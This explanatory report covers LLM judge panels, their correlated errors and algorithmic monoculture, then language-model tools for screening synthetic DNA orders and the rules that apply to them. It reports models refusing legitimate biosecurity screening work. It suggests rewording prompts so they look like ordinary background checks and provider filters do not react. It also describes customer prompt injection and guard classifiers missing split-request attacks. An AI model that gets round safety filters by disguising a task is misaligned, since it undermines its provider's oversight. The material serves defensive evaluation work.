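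Asking the same judge several times adds little information. When Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from the same model, the Qwen3 judges' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. On the LLMBar test set, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. The MiniMax judges' errors correlated at 0.66 to 0.71, so five of their votes were equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes.

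Judges from different companies do only slightly better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items that were each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

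Other panels also have few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, measured 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured about two from 32 judges. Yet the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members. Kohli's comparison is also a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs labeled data to find out which judge is best. Without labels, a panel at least protects against picking a bad judge.

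### Why different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who builds a panel from each company's best model may therefore be choosing the models with the most similar mistakes.

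*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Overlapping training data is one likely cause, and the paper suggests that training on human feedback may also push models toward similar habits.

Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between chatbots, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a chatbot marks the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar 39 models were to nine judges, counting only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves (the average correlation was 0.84), and a link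 remained after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Using a different model as the judge is therefore not enough to make the judge neutral.

### What a panel is good for

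Disagreement within a panel of judges shows which items are in doubt. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for how AI agents handle risk, reports that its five judges were individually right 63% to 74% of the time, but matched the reference label 97.7% of the time when all five agreed. Unanimous verdicts from Kohli's panel were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Kohli's items came from a dataset built to study human disagreement, which may explain part of the difference. A developer who sends only the split votes to a person should also check a sample of the unanimous ones.

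A panel also makes a result depend less on how one model judges harm. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tests a patch meant to restore refusals in fine-tuned chatbots. The patch looked helpful or harmful for some of the chatbots depending on which of three judges scored the replies, so the paper uses their majority verdict.

Averaging several models' scores is riskier than voting, because one lenient model can raise the score of a dangerous reply. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) used three hosted models to grade 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. In crisis conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 30.8% of the messages as failures, GPT-5.4 mini 26.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.7%. Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to a message that failed to get emergency help for a user in immediate danger of self-harm, and the three models' average was above 3, which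 counted as a pass. Flagging every message that any of the models flags avoids this problem but produces more false alarms.

Choosing less similar judges helps somewhat. Li and colleagues took a panel of the most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower on their own. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. Finding such replacements requires human labels, and *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each additional judge uses up more of them.

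### When everyone uses the same model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organizations make the same mistakes because they rely on the same model or very similar ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the idea in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). For example, two employers could each rank applicants with their own staff or with the same algorithm, which is slightly more accurate than either staff. Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both adopt it, the second employer to hire picks from the same ranking as the first and loses the benefit of a separate opinion. Together, the two can make worse hires than if both had used their less accurate staff.

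*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that systems built from shared components may all fail the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom careful people would also have rejected.

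Later work is less pessimistic about hiring markets. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more of them to choose from. Their model also shows that outcomes become more variable for some applicants, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the overall loss in one model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk. These favorable results concern totals and averages, so they don't rule out harm to a person whom every employer rejects.

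Another objection concerns the measurements. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed leaderboard data like that used by Kim and colleagues, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement between models then disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes a question look hard. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and they looked similar only when other companies' models were included. Jo and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

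A panel's majority vote is wrong whenever most of its members are wrong, whether they share a blind spot or the item is hard. The remedy depends on the cause, because a different model might correct a shared blind spot, while a hard item needs more information or a person.

Safety screening differs from hiring because some people are trying to get past it. Suppose five companies that sell synthetic DNA each miss 10% of dangerous orders. If their misses are independent, a buyer who tries all five has a 41% chance that at least one accepts the order. If all five use the same tool, the chance is 10%. Sharing a tool is therefore safer, at least until someone finds a way around it, which would then work at every company. But sharing a tool is worse for honest customers. If it wrongly rejects 10% of them, those customers can't buy from any of the five companies, whereas five independent tools with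 the same error rate would all reject only one honest customer in 100,000. A model update would also change all five companies' verdicts on the same day.

### CRC-Screen, a panel with a certified miss rate

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) combines a panel with two other signals to screen DNA orders, and puts a certified limit on the share of hazards that the screener misses. The test data were 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public protein database.

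The first signal is how closely a protein's sequence resembles those of known toxins. The second is a hazard score from a panel of five models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai, which read the protein's database entry. The third is how close the entry's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its text, is to the embeddings of known toxins' entries. A formula combines the three signals into one score, and raising any one signal can only raise the score.

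Each of the five models on the panel scores an entry twice, and the screener averages the two scores. It then drops the highest and lowest of the five averages and takes the mean of the middle three. If a call fails, the code uses 0.5 as the score. The trimming cancels out one such failure, but if several models refused to score the same alarming entry, the score of a real hazard would move toward 0.5.

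Claude Opus 4.7, one of the panel's members, may have failed on every call, because it rejects custom temperatures and Hasan reports a temperature of 0.7 for the whole panel. If the code sent that setting to Anthropic unchanged, the panel had four working members and a constant 0.5 in place of the fifth. Software between the code and the model may instead have dropped the setting.

The certificate comes from a method called conformal risk control. The developer sets aside *n* known toxins for calibration and picks the highest threshold τ at which

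$$\frac{m(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where *m*(τ) is the number of calibration toxins that score below τ and α is the highest acceptable miss rate. If a new toxin is just like the calibration ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 55 calibration toxins and α = 5%, the threshold may miss one of them, since 2/56 is 3.6% and 3/56 is 5.4%. Even a threshold that misses none can certify only 1/56, or 1.8%. Certifying a miss rate of 0.1% takes 999 toxins.

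Hasan tested the screener on toxins from ten biological families, such as pit vipers and cone snails, each time removing the family from the data used to build and calibrate it. Across the ten tests, the screener caught all 138 toxins and wrongly flagged one harmless protein. Sequence similarity alone flagged every harmless protein, because proteins from a family missing from the reference data resembled nothing in it.

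### What the certificate assumes

The limit holds only if new orders resemble the calibration data, and removing a whole family breaks this assumption. Hasan therefore adds a term for the difference between the two sets of scores, which raises the certified limit from 5% to between 24% and 49%, depending on the family. The certificate also does not cover orders designed to evade the screener, although those matter most in biosecurity.

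The labels are a weaker point. Hasan counted a protein as a toxin if UniProt gave it the keyword "Toxin", and the panel's prompt includes each protein's UniProt keywords. Hasan describes no step that removes "Toxin" from them, so the prompt may have contained the answer. A new order usually has no UniProt entry, so the screener would probably do worse in practice.

The certificate also places no limit on false alarms. Sequence similarity alone met the 5% limit by flagging everything.

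### Replacing a member of the panel

Hasan didn't test what happens when one of the five models changes. In theory, the certificate no longer holds, because it applies only to scores from the panel that produced the calibration data. If a new model scores toxins lower than the old one did, more toxins fall below the old threshold.

With the trimmed average, replacing one member can move the panel's score by at most a third of the gap between the highest and lowest of the other four scores. If the others give 0.6, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9, the panel's score stays between 0.72 and 0.82 whatever the fifth model returns. The score can move much further when the models disagree widely.

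The developer can restore the certificate by rescoring the calibration toxins with the new panel and choosing a new threshold. With 55 toxins, five models and two calls per model for each toxin, this takes 550 calls. As with prompts tuned on an anchor set, choosing between candidate models requires a separate set of toxins. The developer should also check false alarms, because if a new judge gave nearly every item the same score, as Mistral Small 3.2 did in Zhang and Yang's study, recalibrating would keep the miss rate within the limit by flagging far more harmless orders.

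With a panel, each model change has a smaller effect, but changes happen more often. If a hosted model lasts 15 months on average, a five-member panel needs a new member about four times a year. CRC-Screen also gets its embeddings from a hosted OpenAI model, so it depends on six models in total. An unannounced change to any of them would void the certificate without anyone noticing.

### Storing an open-weight model

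Sites that distribute open weights label each version of a model with a revision hash. Like Replicate's content hashes, it identifies the exact files. A developer who keeps a copy of the files can use them even if the site removes them, and no provider can retire, reroute or filter the model. The developer can also set the temperature to 0, read the token probabilities and keep customers' data in-house.

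To reproduce the same verdicts, the developer has to store more than the weights. Rounding errors can change an answer unless the software is deterministic, and quantization can have a large effect. When Keeman and Keeman compressed their own judge to 4 bits per weight, about 16% of its answers broke off early. At 8 bits, 99.7% were clean.

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. The largest need a server with several GPUs, and the models that fit on one GPU are weaker. For judging, this gap may matter less than how a model learned to grade. Keeman and Keeman tried seven open-weight models as judges of mental-health conversations, and six failed. Some couldn't produce the required format, and others gave nearly everything a 4 or 5. The seventh, Gemma 4 26B, gave low scores to replies that deserved them.

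The researchers then trained Gemma on about 2,800 graded examples, which took under five hours on one GPU. Their first attempt stopped reporting whether a conversation involved a crisis, and the second was too harsh. The third caught 92% of crises. That figure measures agreement with scores the researchers derived from the three hosted judges and one psychologist's ratings, so it isn't independent evidence of accuracy. The new judge also learned to mistake flattery for empathy, as the hosted judges did. Storing a model prevents version drift, but it doesn't make the model's errors independent of other models' errors.

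### Small trained classifiers

A classifier that only sorts text can be much smaller than a model that writes it. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained two such classifiers, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, on about 563,000 chatbot replies. The labels were the majority verdicts of seven safety judges. On 42,899 new replies, the smaller classifier had an F1 score of 0.55. The two best LLM judges scored 0.77 and 0.71, while Claude Haiku 4.5 with a simple prompt scored only 0.32 because it flagged too many replies. These scores are rough because the benchmark labels describe the requests, not the replies.

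The smaller classifier missed 42% of harmful replies. The larger one missed 15% but raised many more false alarms. The smaller classifier had the most trouble with attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and missed half of them. Both classifiers receive only the last exchange, so they can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation.

The main advantage of these small classifiers is speed. On a machine that costs $22 an hour, the smaller classifier checked 245 conversations a second and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 checked 1.3. At full load, a million conversations would cost about $25 with the classifier and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guard models of 1 to 9 billion parameters need a GPU to run at a usable speed, whereas Jeon and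 colleagues' classifiers can run on an ordinary processor that costs $0.25 an hour.

A stored model isn't always cheaper, though. Anthropic's November estimate for its comment filter is under $4 per million short posts, with no hardware to maintain. Jeon and colleagues used old GPUs and longer texts, so the comparison is rough, but a developer who wants to save money should check the prices first.

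### Fixed rules and lookups

Some parts of a safety tool need no judgment. Ordinary code can check whether a required field is empty, a score is above a threshold, a sequence matches a database entry or a customer's name is on a sanctions list. Using a language model for these checks can add errors but can't make them more accurate. Code gives the same answer every time, costs almost nothing to run and can show exactly which rule applied.

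Fixed rules fail when a task needs judgment. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on checking AI agents' actions, reports that hand-written rules were right on 48% of unfamiliar cases and a general model on about 84–85%. A common rule in safety testing counts a reply as harmful unless it opens with a standard refusal phrase. In Jeon and colleagues' test, this rule flagged about 75% of the replies, and only about 6% of those flags were correct.

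Lookup results can also change over time, because people update the database. A developer who wants to reproduce a verdict has to save a dated copy, much as they would store a model. New cases still need the current version.

### Comparing the options

A tool can combine these methods. In the reply grader, code could discard empty replies, a small classifier could approve the plainly harmless ones, and a hosted model could score the rest. Suppose the classifier forwards 95% of harmful replies and the hosted model would catch 90% of all harmful replies by itself. Together they catch between 85% and 90%, and the figure is highest when the hosted model would also miss every harmful reply the classifier misses. Correlated errors therefore do less harm here than in a majority vote. A change to the hosted model affects only the replies that reach it.

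| Option | Accuracy | Repeatability | Cost | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model | Often the best for judgment, but depends on the task and prompt | Ends when the provider retires or reroutes the model | Low per item, no hardware | Retesting on the provider's schedule |
| Panel of hosted models | Usually close to its best member; split votes reveal doubtful items | Each change has a smaller effect, but changes come more often | At least one call per member | Retesting or recalibration whenever a member changes |
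| Stored open-weight model | Some months behind the best hosted models; many are poor judges without extra training | Same weights for as long as the developer keeps them; identical answers need deterministic software | GPUs, bought or rented | Serving software, fresh labels and occasional retraining |
| Small trained classifier | Fair on single exchanges, weaker when harm builds up over several turns | High, with the same weights and software | Very low per item, after paying for labels and training | New labels and training when attacks or the policy change |
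| Fixed rules and lookups | Exact for matching and arithmetic, poor for judgment | Complete, if the developer keeps dated copies of the lists | Almost nothing | Updating the rules and lists |

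## Screening DNA orders with a general language model

Companies that sell synthetic DNA need several of these options at once. They check sequences against databases and customers against sanctions lists, and rely on trained staff for doubtful cases. Some are now considering using a general language model for part of the staff's work. Wrongly approving an order might help someone build a pathogen, and wrongly refusing one might hold up work on a vaccine.

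### The sequence and the customer

A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier a sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Sequence screening checks that string for sequences of concern, which are DNA or RNA sequences that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. According to Hasan, suppliers usually run a similarity search against curated lists of pathogen and toxin sequences, and people review the flagged orders.

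In customer screening, suppliers check basic details, such as the name and email address, for each new customer. If an order contains a sequence of concern, they also do legitimacy screening, checking that the customer is who they claim to be and has a valid reason to order the sequence. Many flagged orders are legitimate, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need pieces of dangerous viruses.

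Checking customers costs far more than checking sequences. Acelas and colleagues cite British estimates of £0.95 per gene-length order for legitimacy screening and £0.10 for sequence screening. For orders that sequence screening flags, the estimates rise to £73 for legitimacy screening and £0.53 for sequence screening. Acelas's funding application, *AI to screen DNA orders*, cites a 2015 estimate that follow-up with customers takes 87% of screening time.

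Customer screening is slow because the evidence is scattered and often ambiguous. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) report in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* that customers asked to explain what the DNA is for often write only "research purposes". Most countries have no sanctions list of their own, and a match on an existing list may be a different person with the same name. Email addresses are also unreliable evidence. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal accounts.

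The cost of screening affects how many companies do it. Rose, Alexanian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* that a supplier who pays experts to assess flagged orders has to compete with suppliers who don't. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a think tank's guide for policymakers, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. A cheaper customer check could therefore help a lot, even if it were no more accurate than the present one.

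### Five models and two human screeners

Acelas and colleagues tested whether a language model could take over the searching. They profiled 41 real researchers, found through publications, patents and news articles, and paired each with a simulated order for one of 22 proteins of concern. Twenty-seven had a documented link to work on sequences of concern, either their own or their company's. Seven more did such work at institutions on a US government list of sanctioned and restricted parties. The last seven had worked only on harmless sequences, so their orders didn't fit their background.

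For each customer, the screener had to answer four questions with "flag", "no flag" or "undetermined":

- Does the customer currently work at the institution they named?
- Is it a genuine life-science institution?
- Does the email domain belong to it?
- Is the customer or the institution on a sanctions list?

The screener also had to find earlier work by the customer or institution that related to the ordered sequence.

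The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two open models from China, GLM 4.6 and MiniMax M2. Each ran once with web search alone and once with four extra tools, which searched the US sanctions list, a database of scientific articles, and ORCID (a registry of researchers), for a total of ten configurations. Two of the study's coauthors, both experienced in legitimacy screening, divided the same 41 customers between them and had about 30 minutes for each.

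| | Gemini 2.5 Pro with all tools | Human screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag choices | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Average pass rate on all measures, including quality of sources | 89.8% | 79.7% |
| Time per customer | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Cost per customer | $1.18 | $14.04 |

The first row is a tie, because 41 customers and four questions make at most 164 choices, and the 1.2-point gap is about two of them. Even if all 164 were independent, Gemini's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. Acelas and colleagues calculate that their sample could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 14 points between two screeners, so a model noticeably worse than people could have produced the same result.

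The 90.2% accuracy is also per question. If errors were independent, the tool would answer all four questions correctly for only 66% of customers (0.902⁴). Errors probably cluster on the difficult customers, so the real percentage should be higher, but a reviewer would still have to expect a wrong answer in at least one report in ten.

Of the remaining $1.18, the model and its searches account for $0.10. The other $1.08 pays for a person to spend about 1.2 minutes, at $54 an hour, reading the report and deciding what to do with the order. Neither total includes writing to the customer for more documents. A flagged order that costs £73 probably involves a good deal of this correspondence, so the tool would save only part of that cost.

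The comparison favored the models in several ways. Acelas and colleagues refined the prompt repeatedly on ten profiles, while the human screeners got an earlier version of the instructions and no training for the task. The researchers chose the questions partly because those questions suit a model. The lead author graded the flag choices and could often recognize who had written an answer. Every customer also had a public record of work, which many students and technicians who order DNA lack. Professional screeners might well have beaten the two coauthors, and the models might have done worse on a supplier's real customers.

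### Where the mistakes were

The researchers sorted a random sample of 126 wrong flag choices, made by people and models, into five types. The last column of the table is partly their suggestion and partly an inference from how such tools work.

| Type of error | Example | Share of errors | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing from the criteria | Treating a biology department as outside the life sciences because its university is on a sanctions list | 40% | Explicit rules for the recurring cases |
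| Failed search | Missing that a researcher has moved | 26% | More searches, better sources |
| Missing answer | An empty field or an answer that breaks off | 21% | Code that detects the gap and asks again |
| Ambiguous case | An email domain that a company recently stopped using | 11% | A person's judgment |
| Misread source | Assuming that two neighboring organizations are connected | 1% | Checking claims against the source |

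A developer can fix many of these errors without a better model, but extra tools can also cause errors. Failed searches made up 35% of the sampled errors when models had the database tools and 17% when they had only web search. Models with the databases searched the web less, so they missed information that the databases don't contain. In the search for earlier work, this hurt results most for industry customers, because the article database doesn't index their patents or news coverage.

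Error rates also differed by region. On the email question, the models missed a flag for 15.0% of Chinese customers, compared with under 5% of customers elsewhere. The instructions called for flagging personal addresses, but the models often let them pass if the researcher was otherwise reputable. The sample included only 12 Chinese customers, each screened by ten configurations, so the 15% could come from just two people whom nearly every configuration missed.

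The rule against personal addresses most affects researchers in places where such addresses are normal. A new model version that applied it perfectly would send more honest Chinese and African customers to a second round of questions, so a stricter model would not clearly be fairer. A more lenient version would question fewer of these customers but let more impostors through. Average accuracy could stay at 90% in both cases.

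None of the 41 customers was trying to deceive anyone. In a separate test, Acelas and colleagues gave the models an invented customer who claimed to work at an organization with nearly the same name and web address as a real biotech company. All ten configurations identified most of the warning signs in the profile, but eight still accepted the look-alike organization. Most of the eight had found accurate information about the real company and treated it as evidence for the false one. One invented customer is too few to establish a failure rate, but eight similar failures suggest that a second model would have added little protection.

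A customer can also attack the model through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a document, web page or form field that the model then follows instead of its own prompt. Acelas and colleagues recommend confining customers' text to marked fields and checking each flag against what the databases returned, rather than trusting the model's written answer. They say reports of successful attacks outside research are rare so far.

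### What is left of the 90% figure

Acelas and colleagues left GPT-5, o1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of their study because these models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. Claude Sonnet 4, one version before Sonnet 4.5, completed it. A supplier that moved its screening tool from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 without changing the prompt would often have received refusals instead of screening results.

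A developer may be able to avoid some refusals by mentioning the pathogen only in the search for earlier work. The four flag questions are about a person and an institution and don't depend on the sequence ordered, so the developer could leave the pathogen out of them. The prompt would then look like an ordinary background check. Nobody has published a test of this, and a provider's filters could still react to a customer's own publications.

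The paper appeared on July 13, 2026. By early December, Google was redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model in the study, and Flash graded part of the results. Claude Sonnet 4 is very unlikely to still be available, because it is older than Sonnet 4.5, which has been retired. Grok 4 will be available only as long as its maker, xAI, offers it. GLM 4.6 and MiniMax M2 are the safest of the five models tested for anyone who wants to repeat the study, because people can keep and run their own copies.

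A supplier that built its check on Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore still be quoting 90% for a tool that now runs on a model the study never tested. The loss of accuracy may be small. Average pass rates across the ten configurations ranged from 83.7%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro without the database tools, to 89.8%, for the same model with them. For models that agree to do this job, access to the right databases seems to matter about as much as the choice of model. That is a reason for optimism, but the new model still needs to be tested on known customers before it handles real ones.

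The grading also depended on a model that has since gone. A person graded the flag choices, so the 90.2% doesn't rest on an LLM judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded everything else, which meant 5,412 judgments on the 41 customers and another 14,740 on a larger set of 134. To check it, the lead author regraded 135 of its judgments and agreed with 83% of them. Cohen's κ adjusts such a figure for agreement by chance:

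$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The paper reports a κ of 0.63, which counts as "substantial" on the scale it uses, but this is inconsistent with the 63% chance agreement it also reports. With 83% observed agreement and 63% chance agreement, κ is 0.54, below the "substantial" range. For κ to be 0.63, chance agreement would have to be about 54%.

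The judge model and the person disagreed on about one in six judgments, while the models led people by ten points on the overall measure. The judge also came from the same company as the winning model, and Kim and colleagues found that judge models tend to overrate related models. The claim that Gemini matched people on flags is therefore better supported than the claim that it beat them overall.

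Acelas and colleagues acknowledge that changing proprietary models and random outputs limit exact replication. Privacy limits it further. They published the prompts, code and scoring criteria, but removed the researchers' identities from the profiles and withheld the full answers so that real scientists wouldn't be associated with simulated bioweapon orders. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the same checks, which need a real name to search for, or regrade the old answers with a newer judge. Other teams have to build their own set of customers. A DNA supplier is better placed because it already has records of customers its staff have checked.

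### Cliver and its rivals

Alejandro Acelas and Hanna Palya, who co-wrote the study, set out to build Cliver, a free, open-source tool for customer screening. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a blog post on the preprint, describes it as a screening API released alongside the study. According to the funding application, a free tool would help suppliers that already screen. Acelas doesn't expect the others to start screening just because it becomes cheap. The main hope is that a low-cost tool will make it easier for lawmakers to require screening.

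The application doesn't name Cliver's base model or explain what happens when that model changes, and the paper mentions the tool only as something that could lower the barrier to screening. A supplier would need to know which model Cliver uses and how it handles changes before relying on it. Because the code is open, the supplier can read which model name the program requests, check whether it is a snapshot or an alias, and replace it. But "open-source" describes the code around the model, so if that code calls a hosted model, Cliver is as exposed to retirement and rerouting as any closed product. A supplier that uses a copy run by Cliver's makers would also depend on them to announce changes.

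Someone has to rerun the tests each time a base model is retired, and a short grant may not cover that work. The project had raised $26,000 of the $48,000 it asked for. The team planned to work full-time for three months and then decide whether to continue at a lower level, recruit other people or hand the tool to IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit that supports DNA screening.

One alternative is Aclid, which employs one of the study's authors, already works with some of the largest DNA suppliers, and is adding AI to its product. *safelybio customer screening for dna synthesis providers* describes another tool, Verify. The startup, safely.bio, says Verify beat the best public tool in its own study, which was unpublished at the time. It also warns that suppliers see customer screening as a cost with no commercial benefit and may not buy it without regulation. For any of these products, a supplier should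 ask which model version produced the advertised accuracy and how soon the vendor would report replacing that version.

### Patches for sequence screening

The companies that make sequence screening software can fix it themselves. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether four screening tools could recognize dangerous proteins that AI design software had reworked. The tools could not do so reliably. Developers then patched their software, and the patched tools caught on average about 97% of the altered versions most likely to still work, but still missed about 3%.

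The developers could do this because they controlled the matching method, the database and the release date. They could run the old and new versions on the same sequences, and a supplier could postpone an update that raised too many false alarms. A developer who builds a customer check on a hosted model can edit the prompt or add a tool, but can't correct the model itself. If a new version accepts look-alike companies more readily, the developer has to work around the fault or find another model, usually before the provider's deadline.

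Sequence screening also has a shared test from NIST, the US standards agency, which created a set of sequences, each 200 base pairs long, for checking a supplier's basic screening ability. Six tool developers tried the set and found it suitable, and NIST is preparing a revised version. A similar public test for customer screening would be much harder to build because it would have to include real people, and the correct answers would go out of date as those people changed jobs.

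The two kinds of screening may become more alike. CRC-Screen, for example, includes a panel of language models in its sequence check. A supplier that adopted such a tool would introduce version drift into sequence screening, which has mostly been free of it.

### What the rules ask of a screening tool

When Acelas and colleagues published their study, no country explicitly required DNA suppliers to screen customers. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that changes this for part of the American market. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that NIST has verified, check who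 their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

NIST will write the standards and "red-team" both the tools and the suppliers by trying to get past them. This is a big improvement on suppliers vouching for themselves. As Rose and colleagues noted in 2024, even the main industry consortium audited its members' screening only when they joined. But for a tool on a hosted model, a test result applies only to the model in use that day. If the provider rerouted requests to another model a month later, the tool would keep its certificate even though the tested system was no longer in use. A requirement to report changes of base model and repeat the test would close that gap, but it would add to the work of an agency whose duties under the policy depend, as NTI notes, on available funding.

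Older US guidance already recommends regular testing, but mainly of sequence screening. The US health department's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) advises suppliers to periodically measure how well their sequence screening works and to consider penetration testing to see whether it still identifies sequences of concern. The guide also lists kinds of evidence for checking customers, such as grant numbers, publications and approval by a biosafety committee, and works through seven example cases. It asks suppliers to keep records of any follow-up screening and the reasons for each final decision on an order with a sequence of concern. A supplier could use those records to build an anchor set.

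*UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), asks suppliers to verify each customer's identity and to have customers update their information at least every 18 months. Its section on customer screening sets no accuracy test for the screening tool. The stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was available for about 17 and a half months before Google rerouted it, so even a customer it cleared on its release day would have reached the 18-month limit after the model was gone.

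The rules also include little guidance on automation. Carter and colleagues compared four policies from 2024, and only the US framework, which the November policy has since replaced, explicitly encouraged automated tools for checking identity. The UK guidance and the international standard didn't mention them. A supplier that uses a language model must decide for itself what counts as adequate care.

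The European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in December 2025. It would require suppliers of "biotechnology products of concern" to assess whether a prospective customer has a legitimate need, through checks like those banks make on new clients. This duty would give many more suppliers a reason to buy automated screening.

### Is the tool high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Acelas and colleagues argue that a customer check like theirs falls outside this class because selling synthetic DNA is not among the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing, and because a person makes the final decision on every order. They consider either reason sufficient.

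The argument from the list is strong under current law, but it could fail if the Commission used its power to add entries. Checks that a supplier ran on behalf of the police might also come under the entries on law enforcement, although ordinary checks on its own customers probably wouldn't.

Human review is a weaker defense. Article 6 of the Act exempts some listed systems, but only if they pose no significant risk, which includes not materially influencing the decision. A reviewer who spends 1.2 minutes on a report has to rely on it heavily. Collecting evidence might still be exempt as preparatory work, but the exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, and a report on a named researcher's employer, publications and sanctions status might count as profiling. If DNA sales were added to the list, having a person sign each order might not keep the tool out of the high-risk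 class.

Even if this classification is correct, it does not show how well the tool works. A developer outside the high-risk class has fewer legal duties to test the tool, so more responsibility falls on the people who read its reports.

### What a reviewer would notice

Acelas and colleagues want people to decide whether to ship an order, ask for more information or reject it. They argue against fully automatic screening until there are stronger guarantees of performance. People also handle contact with the customer, which was not part of the model tests. Under the British guidance, the supplier should report an order to the police if follow-up doesn't resolve its suspicions.

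A reviewer can catch an odd report, such as one that cites an irrelevant web page or leaves a field blank. Version drift is harder to see because each report can look reasonable on its own, and one that misses a flag looks just like one for a customer with nothing to flag. Suppose a supplier reviews 20 flagged customers a week, which makes 80 answers to the four questions. If a new model raises the share of answers that miss a flag from 3% to 6%, missed flags rise from about two a week to about five.

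Reviewers would notice a model that became too strict more easily than one that became too lenient, because false flags and "undetermined" answers create extra work and customers complain about delays. A supplier that relied on its staff's impressions would therefore tend to correct strictness and overlook leniency, which is the more dangerous error.

Checking some customers fully by hand would help, but it would reveal a change in the rate of missed flags only slowly. Rechecking one customer in ten, at $14.04 each, would raise the average cost by $1.40 to $2.58, still less than a fifth of the cost of manual screening. If 20 customers were screened a week, the rechecks would cover about 104 a year and find roughly 12 missed flags at the old rate or 25 at the new one, a difference of about one a month.

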